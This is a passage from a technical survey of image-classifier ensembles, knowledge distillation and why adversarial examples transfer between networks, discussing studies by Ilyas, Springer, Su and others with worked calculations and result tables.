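Disagreement that costs the members nothing may still be a poor reason for choosing them. Abe and colleagues built 1,050 mixed ensembles of four networks for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from models of similar performance. Mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of one repeated architecture when their members were equally good. But the best ensembles had the best members, even though the best networks disagreed least. (For ImageNet, Abe and colleagues had only three single-architecture ensembles to compare with, so the advantage of mixing is less certain there.)

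They also varied the width and depth of ResNets. Up to a certain size, larger networks disagreed with each other more and made better ensembles. Beyond that size, larger networks disagreed less, but their ensembles kept improving because each network was better.

An ensemble runs every member on every picture, so a fair comparison would give a single network the same amount of computation. A rough comparison is possible with the accuracies that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues published. A ResNet-101 takes about as many arithmetic operations as two ResNet-50s. It scored 78.4% alone, 1.1 points more than an ensemble of two ResNet-50s and about the same as the average pair of networks with different architectures.

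Combining two networks improves accuracy more efficiently when one of them needs little computation. EfficientNet-B0 needs only about a tenth as many operations as a ResNet-50, and the two together scored 78.7%. Yet EfficientNet-B3 alone scored 80.9% with fewer operations than one ResNet-50, and averaging it with the ResNet-50 raised the score only to 81.0%. These figures suggest that replacing an inefficient network helps more than pairing it with a different one. However, operation counts don't translate directly into running time, and the comparison leaves out the computation needed for training.

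### Opposite responses to rotation

Another way to create disagreement is to train ensemble members to use different kinds of useful features. *Multi-Symmetry Ensembles* (Loh, Han and colleagues, 2023) did this with two groups of ResNet-50s. Before training on class labels, one group learned to give similar features to a picture and its rotated copies. This invariance to rotation should suit flowers, which look much the same from any angle. The other group learned to tell whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so its features had to preserve orientation. That should suit dogs, which rarely appear upside down.

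Loh and colleagues improved an ensemble by about a quarter of a point by including less accurate networks. Their orientation-preserving networks scored 76.9% on ImageNet and their invariant ones 76.0%. An ensemble of five reached 79.17% when chosen only from the orientation-preserving networks and 79.43% when chosen from both groups. When both were available, the search chose an orientation-preserving network first and then largely alternated between the two kinds. Error inconsistency, measured in ensembles of three, was 15.6% for the orientation-preserving networks and 17.5% for the mixture.

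This is close to a comparison at equal compute, since both ensembles contain five networks of the same size, trained in similar ways. The gain was even smaller with fewer networks, and there was none with two. Training on labels alone would have taken less compute than either approach.

Loh and colleagues also report that the orientation-preserving network did better in 47.7% of the classes and the invariant one in 36.3%, with ties in the rest. They take this as a sign that different classes need different responses to rotation. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class. If two networks are equally accurate, and on about 17% of the pictures only one of them is right, with chance deciding which, each would lead in about 43% of the classes. Two training runs of the same network that differed slightly in accuracy could produce the reported split.

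Mixing the two kinds of network helped more on iNaturalist-1K, a large collection of pictures of plants and animals. An ensemble of three orientation-preserving networks scored 59.8%, and a mixed ensemble scored 61.4%. Part of that gain may come from adding better members, because a single invariant network scored 56.3% and a single orientation-preserving one 55.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, the mixed ensemble scored 87.2% and the ensemble of one kind 87.1%.

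### What one network gets right and another misses

Each member added to an ensemble increases the compute needed to run it, so it would be more efficient to teach one network what another has learned. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, first measured how much one network might have to teach another. They drew 466 pairs of ImageNet models from a public library and called one model in each pair the teacher and the other the student. They then measured the share of pictures that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, which they called complementary knowledge.

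Even teachers up to 20 percentage points less accurate than their students correctly classified some pictures that the students missed, amounting to about 2% of all pictures. Roth and colleagues compare this with the 0.1% of pictures that random guessing would get right, and conclude that any two trained models hold significant complementary knowledge.

Random guessing is a very weak baseline. In the study by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, two ResNet-50 replicates with the same architecture and training data differed on 8.5% of the pictures, so each was right on about 4% that the other missed. The 2% of pictures that a much weaker teacher got right and its student missed is therefore no evidence of an effect of architecture. It is also far less than independent mistakes would give, since a teacher with 62% accuracy would then be right on 62% of the 18% that a student with 82% accuracy missed,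 or about 11% of all pictures.

The differences were concentrated in certain classes, though, especially when the teacher was weak, and those classes tended to be related in meaning. This suggests that a weak network can have a speciality worth transferring to a student.

### Teaching without overwriting

Distillation trains a student network to match a teacher network's probabilities as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. If the teacher gives a picture 70% for "ox" and 20% for "barn", the student gets more information than the label "ox" alone provides. The usual loss divides both networks' scores by a temperature $T$, which makes small probabilities larger, and then measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

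In distillation, the student usually starts untrained. Roth and colleagues started with trained students, which could lose what they had already learned. In 400 teacher-student pairings tested on a tenth of ImageNet, ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy by any amount in only 32.5% of cases. Weaker teachers usually made their students worse.

To prevent this, Roth and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original student. For each training picture, the student learned from either the teacher or the frozen copy, whichever gave the correct class a higher probability. This raised the success rate to 92.5%.

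The gains were small. On all of ImageNet, with four teachers per student, the average changes in accuracy were as follows, in percentage points.

| Student | Kind | Original accuracy | Ordinary distillation | With the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-P16 | transformer | 82.89% | +0.13 | +0.65 |
| PiT-B | transformer | 82.44% | +0.33 | +0.55 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 84.57% | −0.51 | +0.33 |
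| SeNet154 | convolutional | 81.23% | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| ResNetV2 | convolutional | 82.80% | −0.09 | +0.23 |
| Mixer-B16 | neither | 82.30% | −0.29 | +0.15 |

The ConvNeXt student gained 0.26 points even from a teacher almost five points weaker. Larger students learned more of what their teachers could teach them, and convolutional students were more likely to lose existing abilities. PiT-B gained 1.04 points when it learned from three teachers in turn, compared with 0.86 from the best single teacher and 0.77 from all three at once.

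A better score after distillation doesn't prove that the student learned something specific from the teacher. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the benefit to a regularising effect, similar to training with slightly softened labels. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that distilled networks learn more visual concepts than networks trained on the raw data, but a higher count doesn't by itself show that the concepts came from the teacher.

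Roth and colleagues have better evidence of transfer. Their students corrected the largest share of mistakes in the classes where the teacher had the most to add, and transfer was almost certain in the teacher's strongest areas. General regularisation would be unlikely to produce gains that match each teacher's strengths so closely. But the students gained much less overall than their teachers could have added, because they forgot some things while learning others.

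### Does the student use the same information as its teacher?

Distillation can make a student more accurate even if the student reaches its answers differently from the teacher. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for more specific similarities between student and teacher by comparing a distilled student with an independent one of the same architecture. They tested three distillation methods, which trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, its middle-layer features, or the relations among its features near the output.

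They first used Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of an image that support a class. With a ResNet50 teaching a ResNet18, and a VGG19 teaching a VGG11, the teacher's map was more often closer to the distilled student's map than to the independent student's. When both students were independent, each was closer to the teacher about equally often. The distilled students had therefore moved towards the same regions as their teachers, though they could still use different clues within those regions.

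A test with colour came closer to measuring what information a network uses. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on randomly recoloured pictures. It then gave the same answer to a picture and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a ResNet18 trained independently. A ResNet18 that learned from the ResNet50's output probabilities reached 82.1%, although it never saw a recoloured picture in training. The figure was considerably lower when the teacher network hadn't trained on recoloured pictures either, so most of the gain evidently wasn't a general effect of distillation.

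Ojha and colleagues explain how this can happen with a linear classifier. A label shows only which side of the boundary a picture is on, and many boundaries can produce the same labels. The teacher's exact score also gives the picture's distance from the boundary. A linear classifier with $m$ inputs has $m$ weights and one constant, so exact scores on enough sufficiently different pictures uniquely determine the teacher's weights and constant.

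In the example of T and S, suppose T's confidence rises with the strength of the texture. A student that used only shape could give the same labels as T, but it would have to use texture to match T's confidence on a weakly textured cat with a clear outline. If texture and shape were always equally clear, the student could match T's outputs using either or both. Real networks aren't linear, so matching a limited set of outputs never determines the student completely.

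Architecture also limits what distillation transfers. A transformer teacher passed on less of its resistance to recolouring to a ResNet18 than a convolutional teacher did. Transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer may be easier, since the distilled transformer that Jiang and colleagues tested behaved much like a convolutional network when patches were missing.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, distillation hardly increased how often the student and the teacher gave the same answer. A student trained independently of the teacher already agreed with it on at least 75% of the pictures, so agreement had less room to rise. The increase was clearer on unfamiliar pictures. For photographs reduced to their edges, agreement between a VGG19 and its ResNet18 student rose from 12% to at least 30% with some distillation methods.

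A student network can inherit its teacher's faults along with its strengths. Ojha and colleagues trained a network to classify gender from photographs of faces, using a set of pictures that gave roughly equal accuracy across seven racial groups. They trained a teacher on a different mix of pictures, which made it more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. A student that learned from this teacher on the first set of pictures was more accurate on average than the original network, but it improved less on that group, so its accuracy was no longer roughly equal across groups.

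## Why does a picture altered to fool one classifier often fool another?

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. Its maker uses only one network, the source, but the picture often fools a second network, the target, as well. This is called attack transfer, and at first it seems hard to reconcile with the evidence that networks use different information. If two replicates can barely use each other's best pixels, it's odd that a change designed around one network's weights should affect another network at all.

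An untargeted attack succeeds if the attacked classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, such as "traffic light" for a panda. Targeted attacks transfer less often, but when they do, they are better evidence that the classifiers use the same information. Two networks could both fail on an altered picture for unrelated reasons, but they are unlikely to both give the attacker's chosen answer unless they respond to the change in a similar way.

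### Transfer needs aligned gradients

Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the target's loss on picture $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\ell_t(x+\delta)\approx\ell_t(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla\ell_t(x).$$

The dot product multiplies the change in each number of the picture by the target's derivative for that number, then adds up the results.

Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers and the source's gradient is $(1, -1)$. Changing each number by 0.1 in the direction that raises the source's loss gives $\delta = (0.1, -0.1)$ and increases that loss by 0.2. If the target's gradient is $(1, 0.5)$, its loss rises by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, a quarter of the source's increase. If the target's gradient is $(-1, 0.5)$, its loss changes by −0.1 − 0.05 = −0.15, so the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

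A real picture has far more numbers, so even weak agreement between the gradients can have a large effect. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the source's loss, and every derivative in both models has a size of 0.001. The source's loss rises by about 1.5. If the target's derivatives have the same sign as the source's for 60% of the numbers, the target's loss rises by about 0.3. If the signs agree only by chance, the effects nearly cancel, and the target's loss typically changes by about 0.004.

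A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer, because the target may have been confident enough to still classify the picture correctly. The approximation also fails for larger changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples violate it, and that networks that behave less linearly are no harder to fool. The paper also cites earlier work which found that the directions that fool one model overlap considerably with those that fool another. That supports the gradient account but doesn't explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients.

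### Patterns too faint for people to see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, and that different networks learn many of the same ones. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

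$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst small change that the rules of the attack allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but stops being useful when an attacker makes small changes to them. For example, suppose a fine pattern makes some pixels brighter by 0.005 in pictures of cats and darker by 0.005 in pictures of dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can turn the cat's pattern into the dog's. The attacker can barely affect an outline that differs from its background by 0.5. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both the pattern and the outline, since both help it classify the training pictures.

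To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every training picture so that a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. In one version of the training set they chose the new class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so every picture from one class got the same wrong label. To a person, both versions look mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called cats. They trained new networks from scratch on each version and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

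| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that learned from the visible objects in the last row's training set would label every picture as the class after the correct one, and would score close to zero on correctly labelled pictures. The CIFAR-10 network instead gave the correct answer for 43.7% of the test pictures and the next class for only 16.2%. It must have learned mostly from the faint alterations, and what it learned also held for unaltered pictures.

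When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. In this case the new network learned the visible objects, presumably because small changes made with such a network don't contain strong enough patterns.

The ImageNet column is harder to interpret. Its nine broad classes combine 203 original classes, 118 of which are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% on a test set with equal numbers of pictures from each original class. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so its figures don't have this problem.

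Some adversarial examples don't work through shared patterns. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. Networks trained on pictures altered this way didn't learn to classify ordinary pictures, which is what the theory predicts for alterations that exploit only one network's peculiarities.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of the faint patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of how the pictures were collected or compressed. They trained a network on pictures altered and relabelled at random, so it could learn only faint patterns. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. It scored 21% to 23%, where chance is 10%,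 so some of its faint patterns must have been tied to visible ones. In the next-class version, where visible evidence misleads the network, it scored only 11% to 14%.

### How VGG differs from ResNet-50

If shared patterns cause transfer, attacks made on a ResNet-50 should transfer best to architectures that readily learn the ResNet-50's patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures they had made with a ResNet-50, then tested them on ordinary pictures. The architectures with higher test accuracy were also the ones whose normally trained networks were fooled more often by attacks made on the ResNet-50. This was also true of targeted attacks.

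The comparison used only five architectures and one source model, so the relationship could easily be weaker than it looks. *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019), a published comment on the work, points out that VGG was far behind the other four and suggests that VGG is worse at capturing the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses.

VGG-16 also scored only 7.1% on the pictures that Palacio and colleagues rebuilt for ResNet-50. Both results would make sense if ResNet-50 relied on patterns that VGG hardly uses. But Palacio and colleagues tested a VGG-16 that was already trained, whereas the VGG here trained on the altered pictures and could have adapted to them. The poor result here is therefore evidence about what the architecture learns easily, while the 7.1% may mean only that unfamiliar patterns disturbed a particular network.

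Although VGG hardly responds to attacks made with ResNet-50's gradients, a decoder's checkerboard made with the same gradients could still be strong enough to ruin its accuracy, because the attacks were limited to tiny changes and the decoder was not. The decoder could also have lowered VGG's accuracy by removing information from the pictures, which the attack results don't rule out.

Ilyas and colleagues adjusted randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures until each produced nearly the same late-layer activity in a standard network as a second picture did. They then gave each adjusted picture the second picture's label. A new network trained on the results scored 87.7% on ordinary test pictures. They report the same outcome with architectures other than the one used to adjust the pictures. So other architectures can still learn a great deal from pictures tailored to one network, even when the object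 a person sees doesn't match the label.

VGG might also rely less on faint patterns of any kind, including ones ResNet-50 doesn't use. In a reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much a tiny change to a picture could change a layer's activity, relative to how much that activity typically differs between two pictures. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as steady as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Repeating the relabelling experiment with VGG as the source would help distinguish between the explanations. If a new VGG learned well from alterations made using another VGG, then VGG and ResNet-50 would be using different faint patterns. If it learned poorly again, VGG would probably be using few faint patterns.

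### Slightly robust sources transfer better

An alteration made with a standard network may exploit patterns that only that network uses. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, reasoned that a source network trained to resist very small alterations would use fewer such patterns. They made targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with several ResNet-50s, adversarially trained to resist alterations of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each target gave the chosen wrong answer. The training in the last column used alterations ten times as large as those in the column before it.

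| Target | Standard source | Slightly robust source | More robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (trained with captions) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

With the standard source, the attacks often transferred to other convolutional networks but hardly ever to the transformer or CLIP, which suggests that architecture matters. Training or preprocessing may matter too, because the target most closely related to the source, a ResNet-50 with a slightly revised layout, was harder to fool than VGG16 or Inception v3.

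Attacks made with a slightly robust source network succeeded more often against every target. Springer and colleagues attribute this to overlap between its features and those of all the standard networks, whose features overlap little with one another. Attacks made with a still more robust source did worse against convolutional targets. The researchers suspect that strong adversarial training stops a source from using faint patterns that the targets still use, so its attacks don't alter those patterns.

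For more direct evidence, they compared features in the layer before the class scores. They slightly altered one picture so that the source's features for it came close to those for a second picture, then measured how similar the target's features were for the altered picture and the second one. With the standard source, the cosine similarity was 0.33 for VGG16 and 0.07 for ViT. It rose to 0.53 and 0.20 with the slightly robust source, and fell back to 0.33 and 0.09 with the most robust one. The attacks' success rates rose and fell in roughly the same way.

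The absolute similarity values are less informative. If a layer's outputs are never negative, any two pictures that activate some of the same units have a positive similarity. For example, the activities (3, 1) and (1, 3) favour different units but have a cosine of 0.6. A similarity of 0.33 could therefore mean some overlap between the networks or none, depending on the similarity for unrelated pictures.

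More importantly, Springer and colleagues didn't test a replicate of the standard ResNet-50 as a target. Without one, we can't tell how much of the low overlap comes from differences in architecture and how much from separate training. Nanda and colleagues' results with ResNet18 replicates suggest that separate training accounts for much of it.

### The same architecture with a different training method

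All the networks that Ilyas and colleagues compared had learned from class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features would help networks that learn without labels. They used three such training methods: recognising altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. After each kind of training, they added a linear classifier that did use labels, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got from the same method with ordinary training pictures.

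On CIFAR-10, pictures rebuilt to hold mainly robust features kept 79% of the ordinary accuracy under contrastive learning, and pictures with mainly non-robust features kept 43%. The lowest figure for non-robust features under any training method was 31%. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, where non-robust features kept 64.5% of the ordinary accuracy under training with labels but only 14.1% under training to remove noise. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method, and that calling them useful features of the data goes too far.

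That conclusion may be too strong, because the test favours features that people can see. In the robust set, the visible object matches the label, so a network that learns the object has learned enough to pass. In the non-robust set, the visible object is unrelated to the label. Training without labels pushes the network to learn the object but does little to make it keep the faint pattern, so the linear classifier added later gets little information about the label. The faint patterns could therefore fail this test even if they predict the class well.

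Tests of the attacks themselves provide more convincing evidence. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred well among a ResNet, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. In this experiment, the training method affected transfer much more than the architecture did.

The results for ViT and CLIP support the same conclusion. The CLIP model that Springer and colleagues attacked is also a vision transformer, but pictures altered to fool the standard ResNet-50 produced the attacker's chosen answer 3.9% of the time on the ordinary ViT and 0.4% of the time on CLIP. CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the training method isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

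Despite this criticism, a narrower version of Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer still holds. Networks trained for the same task on the same data seem to learn many of the same faint patterns, but that doesn't mean every good vision system would learn them.

### Does a network that uses more information make a better source?

Folz and colleagues used attacks to check the ranking of networks from the experiment with rebuilt pictures. They reasoned that if network A uses all the information that network B uses, and more, an attack on A should also fool B, but an attack on B might not fool A.

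Whether this follows depends on how the rules limit the attack. Suppose the gradient of A's loss is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the gradient of B's loss is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. B then uses one of the four numbers that A uses.

| Limit on the change | Attack on A: share of the greatest possible effect on B | Attack on B: share of the greatest possible effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by up to 0.1 | 100% | 25% |
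| The total length of the change may be up to 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

Under the first limit, an attack on A changes all four numbers as much as it can, including the one B also uses. Under the second, it must divide a fixed total change among them, and the advantage disappears. Folz and colleagues used a one-step attack with the first kind of limit, so their prediction is reasonable for that attack, as long as A and B respond to the shared number in the same direction.

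Folz and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 on ImageNet. Pictures altered to fool ResNet-50 transferred best to the other networks, although VGG-16 should have been the best source if, as Palacio and colleagues had concluded, it makes the fullest use of its input. Pictures altered to fool AlexNet transferred worst, which fits AlexNet's low place in the ranking, but Folz and colleagues put this down partly to its lower accuracy.

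VGG-16 was the easiest of the four networks to fool, followed by ResNet-50, AlexNet and Inception v3. Folz and colleagues write that this agrees with the earlier results. The order matches the ranking from the rebuilt pictures at a threshold of 0.8, leaving out LeNet-5. Four networks can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match is some evidence of a connection, though the earlier results included more than one ranking that could have matched.

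But the match is with the wrong quantity. By their own reasoning, the network that uses the most information should be the hardest to fool with attacks from the others, because those attacks would change only part of what it relies on. Using more information might instead give an attacker more to exploit, but that is a different hypothesis, and it predicts the opposite result for VGG-16. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, but poor evidence that the amount of information a network uses determines which direction.

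### A larger comparison favours VGG as the source

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested whether images altered to fool one network also fooled another, using all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. The networks came from seven families, including AlexNet, the VGGs, the Inception networks and the ResNets. Attacks made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 clearly transferred best, whether targeted or untargeted. Attacks made on most other networks transferred mainly within the same family.

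Folz and colleagues had predicted this result but didn't find it. Su and colleagues also found VGG harder to fool with attacks made on other models. For example, attacks on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but attacks on Inception-v2 didn't transfer very well to VGG. That agrees with VGG's place in the relabelling experiment but conflicts with the finding that VGG-16 is the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues note that the model family whose attacks transfer best can vary with the attack method, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two groups may also have used differently trained copies of the models.

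VGG may be a good source for reasons other than using more of the picture. Su and colleagues suggest that attacks on it transfer because the other designs developed from its plain stack of convolutions. Its steady early layers may also make it behave like a slightly robust source. AlexNet is hard to reconcile with that second explanation, because it was the worst source in the smaller experiment even though its early layers are also steady and Su and colleagues found it the hardest of the 18 models to fool directly. It may be past the point at which more robustness makes a source worse, or it may be too inaccurate to share many patterns with better networks.

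One kind of untargeted attack transferred almost 100% of the time between ResNets of different depths, and the same was true within the DenseNets and within the VGGs. Those networks were trained separately, so different random starts can't be what stops attacks from transferring between families. Architecture may not be the reason either, because networks in one family may also have shared a training recipe and preprocessing. Li and colleagues found good transfer across three architectures on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a difference in architecture alone needn't be much of a barrier.

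Resizing an altered picture weakens the attack, so Su and colleagues cropped pictures that were too large for the target classifier and put a white border around those that were too small. Either step could cause mistakes by itself, which makes their figures less exact.

They also seem to have excluded only the pictures that the source got wrong before the attack. VGG-16 was right on 71.5% of ordinary pictures and AlexNet on 56.9%, so even without an attack, AlexNet must have been wrong on at least a fifth of the pictures that VGG-16 got right. Such mistakes inflate the untargeted scores against weak targets but have little effect on the targeted scores, where the VGGs were also the best sources.

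Su and colleagues found that a single-step attack transferred better than attacks that refine the change over many steps. The gradient account may explain this, because each further step follows the source network's gradient more closely, including the parts that no other network shares.

### Ensembles as sources

An attack on several networks at once can follow the average of their gradients, which partly cancels the components specific to each network. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and the private parts are unrelated to the shared part and to one another. The cosine between two networks' gradients is then 1/10. If the attack averages the gradients of four networks, the private part of the average has length 1.5 instead of 3, and the cosine between the average and the gradient of a fifth network, the target, is about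 0.18. The cosine can't exceed 0.32 however many networks the attack averages, because the target's gradient still includes its private part.

Averaging therefore favours weaknesses that the members share with the target. The same cancelling may explain why metamers became recognisable when Lukas and colleagues matched four convolutional networks at once. But averaging helps only if the members have weaknesses in common with the target, so adding more supervised convolutional networks to the source might do little against CLIP if none of them shares its faint patterns.

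A slightly robust network seems to achieve something similar on its own, by relying less on patterns that other networks don't use. Springer and colleagues expected that combining several such networks would work even better, but they didn't test it.

### Ensembles as defences

Combining networks that make different mistakes improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it doesn't necessarily protect against attacks. An ensemble can withstand an attack on one member if the others still give the right answer. An ensemble of three ResNets of different depths probably couldn't, because attacks transfer between them almost every time.

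Even members with very different weaknesses offer limited protection from someone who can attack the whole ensemble. Suppose there are $M$ members whose gradients all have length $g$, and the cosine between any two is $c$. The average gradient then has length

$$g\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,c}{M}}.$$

If the total length of the change is limited, this determines how far an attacker can raise the members' average loss. With four members and $c=1$, the ensemble is no better protected than a single network. At $c=0.5$, the effect of the attack falls to 79% of what it would be on one network, and at $c=0$ to 50%. So four members with completely unrelated weaknesses only force the attacker to make a change twice as large, which may still be too small to see. With 100 members and $c=0.1$, the change has to be about three times as large. (These figures depend on the linear approximation, so they are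 rough.)

One could train an ensemble's members to have unaligned gradients, but low alignment doesn't prove that their weaknesses differ, because a network can keep its weaknesses even when its gradient becomes a poor guide to them. A defence built by Folz and colleagues shows how this can happen. They passed every picture through a tuned autoencoder before it reached a ResNet-50 or an Inception v3. Attacks that used the gradients of the autoencoder and classifier together did much less damage than attacks on an unprotected network.

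Folz and colleagues then attacked the classifier alone and passed the altered pictures through the autoencoder. The one-step attack and a multi-step version did about as much damage as they had without the defence. The classifier still had its weaknesses, and the autoencoder had reproduced the harmful patterns along with everything else the classifier responds to. Adding random noise before the autoencoder restored some protection, but strong noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

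A fair test of an ensemble therefore has to include attacks from outside sources as well as attacks that use its own gradients. The result depends heavily on which outside source is used. For example, an ensemble could take a vote among VGG16, ViT and CLIP, which differ in architecture, training method or both. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, attacks from the standard ResNet-50 made these networks give the chosen wrong answer in 40.0%, 3.9% and 0.4% of cases, respectively. If the attacks succeeded independently against each network, at least two would give the chosen answer for about 2% of the pictures. If every picture that fooled a harder target also fooled the easier ones, the figure would be 3.9%.

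With the more robust source, the success rates were 62.4%, 36.0% and 26.7%. The same two calculations give 37% and 36%. An ensemble tested only against the standard source would have looked almost immune to targeted attacks.
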